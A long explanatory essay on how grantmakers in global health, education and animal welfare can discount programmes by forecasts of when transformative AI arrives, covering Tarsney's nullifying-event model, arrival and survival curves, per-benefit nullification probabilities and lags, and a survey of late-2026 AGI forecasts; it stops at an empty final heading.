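# Discounting Non-AI Interventions by Forecasts of When Transformative AI Arrives

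## What a nullifying event is, and why an AI arrival date can be treated as one

Many health, education and public policy programmes do most of their good years after someone pays for them. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive before those benefits do. Discounting a programme by AI timelines means reducing its estimated value to account for the chance that AI comes first and the later benefits stop mattering.

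Suppose a charity pays in 2027 to treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms. The main benefit is that the children earn more as adults, say $100 a year more each from 2035 onward. Then, in 2032, AI remakes the economy. If the new economy makes everybody rich, the children will be well off whether or not anyone treated them. If employers no longer need human labour, a healthier worker earns nothing extra. If the change ends in catastrophe, nobody is left to earn. In all three cases, the grant loses the benefit that justified it and keeps only what the children gained before 2032, in health or days at school.

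The online essay *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* concludes that anyone who expects AI to arrive within about ten years and to go fairly well should be much less keen on programmes that raise incomes slowly, such as deworming. Conrad (2026) thinks that funders outside AI have mostly not made this adjustment, in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*. Conrad, who makes grants for alternative proteins, wrote the piece quickly and gave about a 70% chance that some version of its thesis is right.

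If the arrival date were known to be 2032, grantmakers could simply add up the benefits before then. But they have only a probability distribution over dates, so they need a way to turn it into a weight on each future year.

### Tarsney's model

The philosopher Christian Tarsney built such a weight for a different purpose in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Tarsney asked whether this view holds up against the worry that nobody can predictably influence the far future.

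The model covers interventions that try to put the world into a target state it would otherwise not be in. Tarsney's working example is spending $1 million on research into pandemic risks, where the target state is that an intelligent civilization still exists. The same money could instead fund public health work worth 10,000 years of healthy life.

How much good the attempt does depends partly on how much better the target state is and how much the money raises the chance of reaching it. It also depends on persistence, meaning that the target state tends to last once reached, and complement persistence, meaning that the world would have stayed in the worse state without the intervention. A law against caging hens lacks persistence if the next parliament repeals it. If farmers would have given up cages three years later anyway, complement persistence is low, and the law makes only three years'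 difference even if it stands for a century.

Tarsney calls the events that end the difference exogenous nullifying events, and they come in two kinds:

- A negative event puts the world into the worse state whatever anyone did earlier.
- A positive event puts the world into the target state whatever anyone did earlier.

In a critique of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry illustrate negative and positive nullifying events with a donor who pays to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A negative event would be an asteroid that wipes out civilization anyway, and a positive one would be another intelligent species evolving on Earth after humans die out. After either event, it no longer matters, in expectation, whether the donor's work succeeded.

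The value of the intervention is then

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the intervention raises the probability of the target state at the start, v(t) is how much better the target state is than its complement in year t, and r is the expected number of nullifying events of both kinds per year. The integral runs to the date after which no difference can remain, such as when the last stars die.

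The factor e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t. This differs from the probability that the world is still in the good state. After a positive event, the world is in the good state, but the intervention deserves no credit for that.

When v is constant and the horizon is long, the integral comes to v/r. The total is equivalent to 100 years of benefit at a rate of 1% a year and 10 years at a rate of 10%. In Tarsney's version without space settlement, 99% of the value falls within about 461 years at 1% and about 46 years at 10%.

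Growiec, in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, describes the arrival of AI as a threshold beyond which civilization will either strongly accelerate its growth or vanish. For the dewormed children, the boom would be a positive nullifying event and the catastrophe a negative one. A grantmaker can therefore apply the discount without first settling whether AI will go well, as long as both outcomes would end the benefit. Some benefits don't meet that condition, because a person whose life a programme saved may gain a great deal from a boom.

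### Independence from the grant

An event counts as "exogenous" here as long as, as far as the decision-maker can tell, its probability is the same whichever option they choose. Tarsney counts self-destructive wars as exogenous, although people start them.

The reason lies in the algebra. Let T be the unknown date of the event, and let b(t), the benefit profile, be how much good the programme does in year t if nothing nullifies it. The programme pays out until T, so its expected value is

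E[∫ b(t) dt from 0 to T] = ∫ b(t) × Pr(T > t) dt

This measures the difference the grant makes because the grant doesn't change the distribution of T, and everything else in the world cancels out of the comparison.

If the grant shifts T, the cancellation fails, and the calculation needs another term. This term is the change in the probability that the event has happened by each year, multiplied by the whole difference in value between the world before the event and the world after it. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing AI forward by a year, and a year of the new economy is worth $100 trillion more than a year of the old one. The extra term is then $100 million, more than most grants could achieve by their intended route. If AI's arrival would be a disaster, the term is negative. The method therefore suits bednets, school meals and hen welfare, but not research on AI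 safety or lobbying over chip exports, where changing the date or the outcome is much of the purpose.

b(t) can introduce a less obvious dependence. It has to describe the benefit in year t *given* that AI has not yet arrived. A forecast of wages in 2040 that already averages in some chance of an AI boom is the wrong input, because the sum would then count the boom twice.

### From millennia to decades

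Tarsney's model starts 1,000 years from now, a point about which no one has detailed information, and holds r constant from then on. Tarsney defends the constant rate partly as a simplification and partly as an assumption deliberately unfavourable to longtermism, since many people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall over time. Friedman and colleagues object that a sceptic about persistence will never grant that an effect lasts through the first thousand years.

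For a grant whose benefits arrive by 2050, the risk of a nullifying event has to be counted from today, and that objection no longer applies. Tarsney's r combines every event that could end the difference an intervention makes, most of them unknown. Over the next few decades, the arrival of transformative AI may outweigh the rest, and people publish forecasts of its date. Conrad offers the 2024 US election as a smaller precedent for a single datable event. In 2023 and 2024, global health and climate funders did not properly allow for a roughly even chance that Donald Trump would win, and the cuts to American aid and climate spending then caught most of them unprepared.

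The risks also differ in size. Tarsney is reasonably confident that r in the pandemic example is below 1% a year, and allows that it could be many orders of magnitude smaller. Conrad treats a 25–60% chance of transformative AI within five years as a serious possibility, which is roughly 6–17% a year. There is also no reason for the yearly figure to stay constant. A forecaster may think arrival is unlikely next year, most likely in the early 2030s, and less likely in the 2040s.

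A constant r cannot express that, so three linked quantities take its place.

The **arrival curve**, F(t), is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by time t, counted from today. It starts at zero and never falls.

The **hazard**, h(t), is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is calculated as h(t) = F′(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F′(t) is the slope of the arrival curve.

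The **survival curve**, S(t), is the probability that no nullifying event has ended the benefit by time t. If AI is the only such event and ends the benefit the moment it arrives, then

S(t) = 1 − F(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

If h(u) is a constant r, the right-hand side becomes e^(−rt), which is Tarsney's factor. If AI would end only some benefits, or would take years to reach the people concerned, S(t) is greater than 1 − F(t).

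The table uses an invented arrival curve, counted from the end of 2026. The last column shows the survival curve for a constant hazard of 5.6% a year, which gives the same survival probability in 2050.

| End of year | Arrival curve F(t) | Survival curve S(t) | Average yearly hazard since the row above | S(t) with constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 2028 | 10% | 90% | 5.1% | 89% |
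| 2030 | 30% | 70% | 11.8% | 79% |
| 2032 | 45% | 55% | 11.4% | 71% |
| 2035 | 55% | 45% | 6.5% | 59% |
| 2040 | 65% | 35% | 4.9% | 45% |
| 2050 | 75% | 25% | 3.3% | 25% |

On this curve, a dollar of extra earnings at the end of 2035 counts for 45 cents. At the constant rate, it would count for 59 cents, nearly a third more, even though the two curves match at 2050.

The hazard in a given year is the rise in F(t) divided by the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived. Between 2032 and 2035, F(t) rises by about 3.3 percentage points a year, but the probability that AI has not arrived is only 55% at the start of that period, so the hazard is about twice as large as the yearly rise. The hazard's later decline need not mean that AI becomes harder to build, because slower forecasts will have gained credibility if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040. Tarsney notes the same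 effect when r itself is uncertain. A constant hazard makes eventual arrival certain, so a forecaster who thinks transformative AI may never arrive needs a hazard that falls fast enough for F(t) to level off below 100%.

### What this discount is not

Economists already discount future benefits, for reasons that have nothing to do with nullifying events. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for UK officials appraising public projects, sets out the usual parts:

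- Pure time preference is society's impatience, its preference for having a benefit now over having the same benefit later. The February guidance put it at 0.5% a year.
- The wealth effect reflects the fact that an extra pound does less for a richer person. It equals the growth rate of consumption multiplied by a number for how quickly the value of extra money falls as people grow richer. The guidance used 2% growth and a multiplier of 1, giving 2% a year.
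- An allowance for catastrophic risk added another 1%, for a total of 3.5%.

The UK government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, after a review by two economists (University of York, 2026). In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept time preference at 0.5%, lowered assumed growth to 1.5% and raised the multiplier to 1.25. They complained that the allowance for catastrophe had combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence without specifying how much each contributed. They recommended that officials account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits rather than in the discount rate.

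The same treatment suits AI arrival. The survival curve multiplies b(t) year by year, so it can change with the forecasts and differ between programmes, unlike a few percentage points added to a general discount rate. Anyone applying the curve should check that the existing rate, including the one used by the charity evaluator GiveWell, does not already account for AI arrival.

With Freeman and Groom's parameters, $1 of extra earnings at the end of 2035, nine years out, is worth 96 cents after discounting for time preference alone and 85 cents after discounting for the wealth effect alone. Discounting by the survival curve in the table alone leaves 45 cents, and applying all three leaves 36 cents. Someone who rejects pure time preference can set it to zero without changing the 45 cents. These parameters are British, and HM Treasury warns that its rates may not suit aid projects, because growth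 and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries.

The wealth effect is harder to separate from the nullifying event, because an AI boom would itself make people richer. With a multiplier of 1.25, an extra dollar is worth about one-eighteenth as much to someone whose income has grown tenfold. A grantmaker can treat the boom as an event that ends the benefit, or can reduce the benefit to one-eighteenth of its value, but doing both counts the boom twice. The simplest rule is to base the wealth effect on growth without transformative AI and account for the boom only in the survival curve. The wealth effect also depends on the kind of benefit. The Treasury's February guidance left it out for health, reasoning that an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person, and so discounted health at 1.5%.

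Market interest rates alone can't separate expectations of an AI boom from expectations of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that under standard theory either prospect would raise long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. In their simple model, this means investors had come to expect less growth, less existential risk, or both, but it's impossible to tell which from the yields alone.

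### The order of work

1. Choose the event. Name something a forecaster could date, and decide how likely it is to end each of the programme's benefits and how soon after arrival.
2. Build the arrival curve for that event, year by year, from published forecasts. A forecast of a narrower milestone, such as the automation of AI research, needs an adjustment before it can stand in for transformative AI.
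3. Compute the persistence multiplier, M, the share of the programme's value that is left. Multiply b(t) by S(t) in each year, add up the results, and divide by the sum of b(t) alone. Time preference and the wealth effect should already be inside b(t).
4. Carry the uncertainty through. Forecasters disagree, so repeat the sum for several arrival curves and weight the results by how credible each curve is.
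5. Decide. Multiply the programme's original cost-effectiveness by M and compare it with the alternatives, including fast interventions that deliver their good within about a year and lose little to the discount.

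## Deciding which benefits the arrival of AI would end

AI could end the extra adult earnings from deworming without affecting the gains in childhood health, so a grantmaker has to list a programme's benefits before discounting any of them. Each benefit then needs a specific account of how AI would end it, because many good things would continue even in a very different world.

### Three routes

In the worst case, AI kills everyone or society collapses. Almost every benefit would then end because nobody would be left to enjoy it, so the analysis can apply the same probability of catastrophe to every benefit. Doing so rarely changes the ranking of two programmes whose benefits fall in the same years. A collapse with survivors is less clear-cut, since a healthy farmer would still do better than a sick one.

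AI might instead solve the problem that the programme set out to solve. This ends the programme's benefit only if the same people would have got the same thing, by the same year, without the grant. A vaccine sold only in Boston doesn't protect a child in Niger, and a cure for worms in 2032 doesn't restore the schooling a child lost in 2027. The benefit of a campaign against hen cages could also end this way, if shoppers become so rich that they no longer notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs.

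Donors who think about AI timelines tend to consider two outcomes, catastrophe and abundance. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who has pledged to give to charity, describes both in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* If superintelligence goes horribly, ScienceMon writes, they won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. The argument in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* depends on the same two outcomes, but they appear only in a footnote.

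That leaves out a third possibility, in which people survive and still have the problem, but something the programme relied on is gone. To account for this, an evaluator can ask what has to exist in a given year for the benefit to arrive, and whether it would still exist. A course that prepares young people for call-centre work helps them only while call centres are hiring. A restaurant chain's pledge to buy cage-free eggs helps hens only if the chain still exists, still buys eggs, and has managers who feel bound by their predecessors' promise. A law helps only if a government enforces it. When these conditions fail, the grant loses its benefit, even if the people or animals it was meant to help are worse off than before.

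This kind of loss can also come years before transformative AI arrives. For example, call centres could stop hiring once AI handles phone calls well. If a narrower event like this would end the benefit, the grantmaker should forecast when that event will happen.

### Setting q and L

The grantmaker now has to estimate two numbers for each benefit. The **nullification probability**, q, is the probability that transformative AI ends the benefit, given that it arrives. The **transfer lag**, L, is the time from when transformative AI arrives to when it affects the people or animals the programme serves.

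These numbers can matter as much as the forecast. On the invented arrival curve used earlier, a dollar of extra earnings at the end of 2035 counts for 45 cents if AI is certain to end the benefit as soon as it arrives. If q is 50% and L is five years, the survival curve becomes S(t) = 1 − q × F(t − L). F is 30% at the end of 2030, so the same dollar counts for 85 cents.

Both numbers are judgements, because transformative AI has never arrived before and the people who forecast its date seldom estimate what it would do to a maize farmer's income. Since q is conditional on arrival, someone who doubts that AI will arrive soon should express that doubt in the arrival curve and estimate q as if AI had arrived.

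One programme can need several different pairs of numbers. Suppose a charity teaches girls in a rural district to read:

- Some of them will earn more as clerks. AI is good at clerical work, so q is high and L is short or even zero.
- Some will be able to read the instructions on a packet of medicine. A phone that reads the packet aloud would do the same job, but only once the family has a phone, a signal and somewhere to charge it. q might be middling and L several years.
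- Some will enjoy reading for the rest of their lives. Short of a catastrophe, it is hard to see why AI would end that, so q is low.

The lag between AI's arrival and the end of a given benefit can also depend on how AI ends it. A catastrophe might reach a village within days of reaching California, while prosperity could take decades.

In this simple version, a benefit either ends or continues in full. AI will often only shrink a benefit, which in practice can be counted as continuing if most of it would remain. A finer treatment is possible, but it would require a more precise estimate of q than anyone can make.

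### The case for a high q and a short lag

The main argument for a high q is that AI could make economies grow so fast that small income gains stop mattering. *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026) explains how. A factory that doubles its robots but keeps the same staff doesn't double its output today, because some tasks still need people. As machines take over those tasks, the shortage of workers limits production less. Factories can then use their output to buy more machines, which produce more output.

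Economists who study explosive growth often define it as growth of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* reports this definition but regards the main studies as useful thought experiments with limited methods. In the simulations described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth becomes explosive at around the point where machines can do every economically valuable task. This happens even when the simulations include nervous investors and too little spending on AI research, and assume that workers never move to other tasks.

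If incomes grow 30% a year, they rise almost fourteenfold in a decade, and someone on $1,000 a year whose income kept pace would have about $13,800. An extra $100 a year from deworming would fall from a tenth of that person's income to less than a hundredth. With the multiplier of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for the wealth effect, the $100 would be worth less than 4% as much as before, so the benefit would in practice have ended.

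The lag might also be short. According to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026), the World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says AI is spreading faster than electricity and the internet did. A farmer also doesn't need a data centre nearby to use an AI adviser.

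This arithmetic, however, assumes that the deworming gain stays at $100 while the rest of the person's income grows. If deworming makes a worker 10% more productive, and the boom raises wages fourteenfold, the gain grows to $1,380 a year. That is worth exactly as much to the worker as the original $100 was if the multiplier is 1, and about half as much if it is 1.25, so in neither case has the boom ended the benefit.

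The growth argument therefore requires the new money to reach poor people by some way other than their wages, such as a government payment, so that the wage gain becomes a trivial part of their income. If wages disappear, the gain ends whether or not anybody makes up the loss. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* partly anticipates this objection. It suggests that even if the gains from deworming and AI add together, we should be especially unsure of our ability to predict a grant's effects in such a world. That uncertainty is a good reason for a wide range on q, but it doesn't by itself show that q is high.

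### The case for a low q or a long lag

Growth may be much slower than 30% a year. Proenca reports that the economists Moll and Imas think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline. They expect slow adoption, a lot of physical work that AI can't yet do, and a shift in spending towards things that stay scarce. At those rates, incomes would rise by roughly 50–60% over a decade, and an extra $100 would still be well worth having.

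Even fast growth might stay in rich countries for a long time. One commenter on *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* argues that the relevant date is when AI does enough for a programme's beneficiaries to undermine the programme, which could be long after AI exists. History gives this some support. The technologies of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world, but income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

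The comparison exaggerates the lag that a grantmaker needs, though. An extra $100 a year becomes trivial in Mali once Mali is much richer than it is now, even if it hasn't caught up with Britain. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note to the same essay, models an economy in which machines take over more tasks as automation gets cheaper, and poorer economies follow the richest ones at a fixed lag. If a country is ten years behind, the leaders are about 1.2 times as rich as it is when they grow at 2% a year, and nearly 14 times as rich when they grow at 30%. The income gap is much wider at the faster rate, but the poorer country's boom still comes ten years after the leaders' boom, so L is ten years.

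Proenca also describes how a country could miss the boom altogether. Robots in rich countries would undercut exports that depend on cheap labour. High returns in rich countries would attract capital that might otherwise go to poor ones, which would then pay more to borrow. And AI that does office work would add little in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which lacks roads, trucks and houses and where most people farm. Proenca calls this close to a worst case. Even then, people would get better medicines, better education and cheap chatbots, so AI could end the benefit of a health or tutoring programme without reducing the value of extra income.

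The most detailed case for caution is Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, first asks what holds low- and middle-income countries back, and then whether AI would ease that constraint. Development economists give three broad answers to the first question, and each has different consequences for q.

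**Geography.** Tropical countries suffer more from disease, heat, poor soils and the cost of transport. Rethink Priorities is most hopeful about AI's help with these problems. Neglected tropical diseases are roughly 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. AI could speed up the search for vaccines and treatments, read scans where there are no specialists, help breed drought-resistant crops faster and improve tropical weather forecasts. Weather advice by text message has already raised yields by as much as 66% in sub-Saharan Africa.

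A grantmaker should therefore take seriously the chance that AI solves a health or farming problem without the grant. But a diagnosis is little use without a clinic that has staff and drugs, so how soon people benefit depends on what Rethink Priorities calls absorptive capacity, the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use a new technology. Useful technology doesn't necessarily make a country rich, either. The mobile money service M-Pesa reduced poverty in East Africa and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. An AI tool could make a weather service unnecessary and still leave farmers so poor that extra money would help them a lot.

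**Institutions.** Many economists think bad government does more than bad soil to keep countries poor. Rethink Priorities expects AI to help countries that already have decent institutions and perhaps harm those that don't. Software can find tax evaders, but a government that protects rich evaders won't use it. Cheap surveillance lets rulers suppress dissent instead of providing schools and roads. Automation could also reduce rulers' need for workers, which was one of the main pressures that made them share power in the past. Demand for minerals brings money to some of the weakest states. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, unregulated mining of rare earths boomed and helped finance the regime.

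If a ruling elite keeps the proceeds of an AI boom, the boom doesn't make a cash transfer or a deworming programme redundant, so q should be lower for income gains in badly governed countries. It should be higher for programmes that work through public pressure. Publishing school budgets, for example, does very little good once it is dangerous for parents to complain about missing money.

Poor countries have most reliably become richer by moving workers from farms into factories that export. Rethink Priorities fears that automation in rich countries will close this path, and that AI will also take the call-centre, data-entry and basic coding jobs that some economists saw as an alternative.

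This affects different benefits in opposite ways. A grant that trains people for export jobs may lose its benefit because those jobs may not exist, but a grant that raises the income of subsistence farmers becomes harder to replace because the farmers stay poor. The direct threat to existing jobs looks smaller in poorer countries than in rich ones. In World Bank figures reported by IANS, which don't include factory jobs that are never created, generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries.

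Rethink Priorities argues that AI would bring broad prosperity to poor countries only if geography were their main obstacle, AI did little harm to their institutions, and they could still grow through manufacturing or had a credible alternative. It doubts all three conditions and expects real but partial gains. Its analysis doesn't focus on superintelligence, so a reader who expects machines that can build the roads and run the clinics could accept most of what it says about the next few years and still set q high for the period after such machines appear.

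In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Their argument applies in rich countries as well. Two of them set out this idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In their medical example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm.

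Kapoor and colleagues think such delays can be shortened. They want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster, and they criticise people who mention the bottleneck and stop there. A grantmaker who relies on their argument for a long lag should ask who is trying to shorten it, and whether AI would help them do it.

Slow adoption is also easy to count twice. Transformative AI is defined by how much the economy or society has changed, so slow adoption by companies and hospitals in rich countries delays its *arrival* and should be included in the arrival curve. L should include only the further wait before the change reaches the people the programme serves. If the forecast is for an earlier milestone, such as the first AI that can do any desk job, L should also include the slow adoption in rich countries.

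For the incomes of very poor people, the evidence is too weak to justify a q close to 0% or 100%. Growth from AI would raise their incomes only if someone shared the proceeds with them, and obstacles would delay those gains only if AI couldn't remove the obstacles itself. A q near 100% is easier to defend for a job that AI can already almost do, because AI could replace the worker even without an economic boom or anyone sharing the proceeds.

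### How q changes between scenarios

A single figure for q averages over worlds that have little in common. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. It sketched four possible futures:

- **A compressed century of medicine.** AI achieves many decades of biological progress in a few years. Regulators and delivery systems become the obstacle, especially for the global poor.
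- **Uneven research.** AI speeds up reading the literature and designing molecules much more than laboratory work, trials or manufacturing.
- **Explosive growth.** Ending poverty quickly becomes technically possible, and the obstacle is getting the money to poor people and keeping up political support for aid.
- **A missing rung on the development ladder.** Production moves back to rich countries and exports of remote services dry up. Poor countries collect less tax from workers and struggle to pay for health and welfare.

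The scenarios can overlap, and Coefficient Giving attaches no probabilities to them. The table applies them to three benefits.

| Scenario | Extra farm earnings from deworming in 2027 | Pay after call-centre training | Discovery of a drug for a neglected disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed century of medicine | Low q: a later cure can't restore lost schooling | Low q from medicine alone | High q: AI would have found a drug anyway |
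| Uneven research | Low q | Low q from research alone | High q for designing the molecule, lower for testing it |
| Explosive growth | High q if the gains reach farmers, low if they don't | High q: AI does the job | High q if anyone pays to look for the drug |
| Missing rung | Low q: farmers stay poor | High q: the jobs have gone | Depends on progress in medicine |

All four leave out catastrophe, because Coefficient Giving handles catastrophic risks through a separate fund, so a grantmaker has to add it back before computing q. Suppose the grantmaker thinks that, if transformative AI arrives, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance of a boom that reaches poor farmers, and a 60% chance that farmers stay poor. For the deworming earnings, the grantmaker sets q at 100%, 90% and 20% in those three outcomes, respectively. The weighted average is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.12, or 49%. For call-centre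 pay, the grantmaker uses 90% instead of 20% in the third outcome, and the average is 91%.

The 49% is the right weight if the lag is the same in all three worlds, but it doesn't match any one of them. Most of it comes from the shared boom, so the estimate depends mainly on whether the proceeds of AI will reach farmers. Someone who raises the chance of a shared boom from 30% to 60%, and lowers the chance that farmers stay poor to 30%, gets a q of 70%.

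Some investments become more valuable when AI arrives. If medicines start to arrive faster than regulators can assess them, a country that has already trained its regulators gets the medicines sooner. Coefficient Giving also suggests work on digital identity and payment systems, and on tax systems that rely less on wages. If a boom produces money for the poor, a payment system that reaches every adult could be far more valuable than it is today. Many of these investments take years to prepare, so they help only if the work is far enough along when AI arrives.

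A nullification probability can't go below zero, so it can't express that gain. The gain should go on a separate line as a benefit that begins when AI arrives, with its own estimate of how likely it is to be needed. The payment system's ordinary benefits, such as cheaper transfers next year, stay on another line with their own q. Otherwise a grantmaker could discount the system heavily for AI and miss the main reason to build it.

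### A template

Each benefit has three rows. Each possible future counts only under the route that would end the benefit first, so the three values of q add up to no more than 100%. The reason should be specific enough for a colleague to disagree with it.

| Benefit | Route | q | Lag, L | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Everyone dies or society collapses | | | |
| | The problem is solved without the programme | | | |
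| | The setting disappears | | | |

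## Turning published AI forecasts into an arrival curve

Once a grantmaker has a q and an L for each benefit, the missing input is the arrival curve, F(t). Nobody publishes one that can go straight into the calculation. Forecasters usually give a single year, or the probability of arrival by a single year, and most forecast something narrower than transformative AI.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

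The AI Futures Project, a group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, forecasts some of the earliest arrival dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. This means AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

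A week later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts when "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) will arrive, meaning an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. His earlier estimate was a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026, he raised it to a provisional 65% before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The wording matters when copying such figures, because "by 2028"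 may include the whole of 2028 and "before 2028" does not.

In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was about 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates, from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) surveyed in April and May 2026. AGI here means a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.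 The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065.

Those three figures are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they need multiplying by 80% before they go into an arrival curve. They become 20%, 40% and 60%. The year with a 50% chance of arrival is then about 2057, though the headline median is 2050. (Multiplying one median answer by another is only approximate, but it's much better than ignoring the condition.)

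| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
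| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI's impact at least matches that of agriculture | 35% by 2040 |

The last row comes closest to transformative AI as defined here. The panel rated AI's likely impact in 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% probability to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Something as big as the industrial revolution belongs above electricity, so adding the two gives a reasonable estimate of 35%.

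The same experts gave only about 20% to AGI by 2039. The difference from the 35% may arise partly because that figure is an average, which a few very confident people can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. AI could also transform society before it meets the panel's strict definition of AGI.

Two older estimates are now only of historical interest. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median date of 2060 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts repeated the survey fourteen months later with 2,778 participants, the median was 2047. Ajeya Cotra's influential model used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate when computers would have enough processing power for transformative AI. It gave a median of about 2050 in 2020, and Cotra revised her estimate to about 2040 in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report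 that analyses using newer trends in this kind of model now give dates around 2030.

### From a few points to a curve

To draw a curve, the grantmaker needs at least three quantiles from a forecaster, each pairing a year with the probability of arrival by then. A median alone is not enough, because a person who is sure of 2035 and a person who has no idea can have the same one. A most likely year is even less useful. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who had used 2027 as the median would have discounted the late 2020s too heavily.

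At least one quantile should fall within the years when the programme pays off. The expert panel's first quantile is 2039, so its forecast gives little information about how the first 20% of probability is spread over the preceding 13 years, the years that matter most for many grants.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of this within 20 years gave a median answer of 30% (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A grantmaker who can question a forecaster directly should ask both ways, then show the forecaster any contradiction.

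How the event is described can change the forecast even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance that machines can do all tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations are automated only by 2116. Since occupations are made of tasks, the two dates should be close. Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of one event and, with a different averaging method, gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

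The next step is to fill in the years between the points. A simple method holds the hazard constant between each pair of neighbouring points. If survival is S₁ in year t₁ and S₂ in year t₂, then for any year between them

S(t) = S₁ × (S₂/S₁)^((t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁))

For the expert panel, survival is 100% at the end of 2026 and 80% at the end of 2039. At the end of 2035, it is 0.8^(9/13), or 86%. A straight line between the two points also gives 86%.

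Any fitting method works if the curve passes through every point. Earlier analysts of the AI Impacts surveys fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like shape with a long right tail, to each person's three answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of the three. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Replacing the gamma hardly changed the average over all respondents, but a grantmaker using a single person's forecast can't average out the error.

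### The tail after the last forecast

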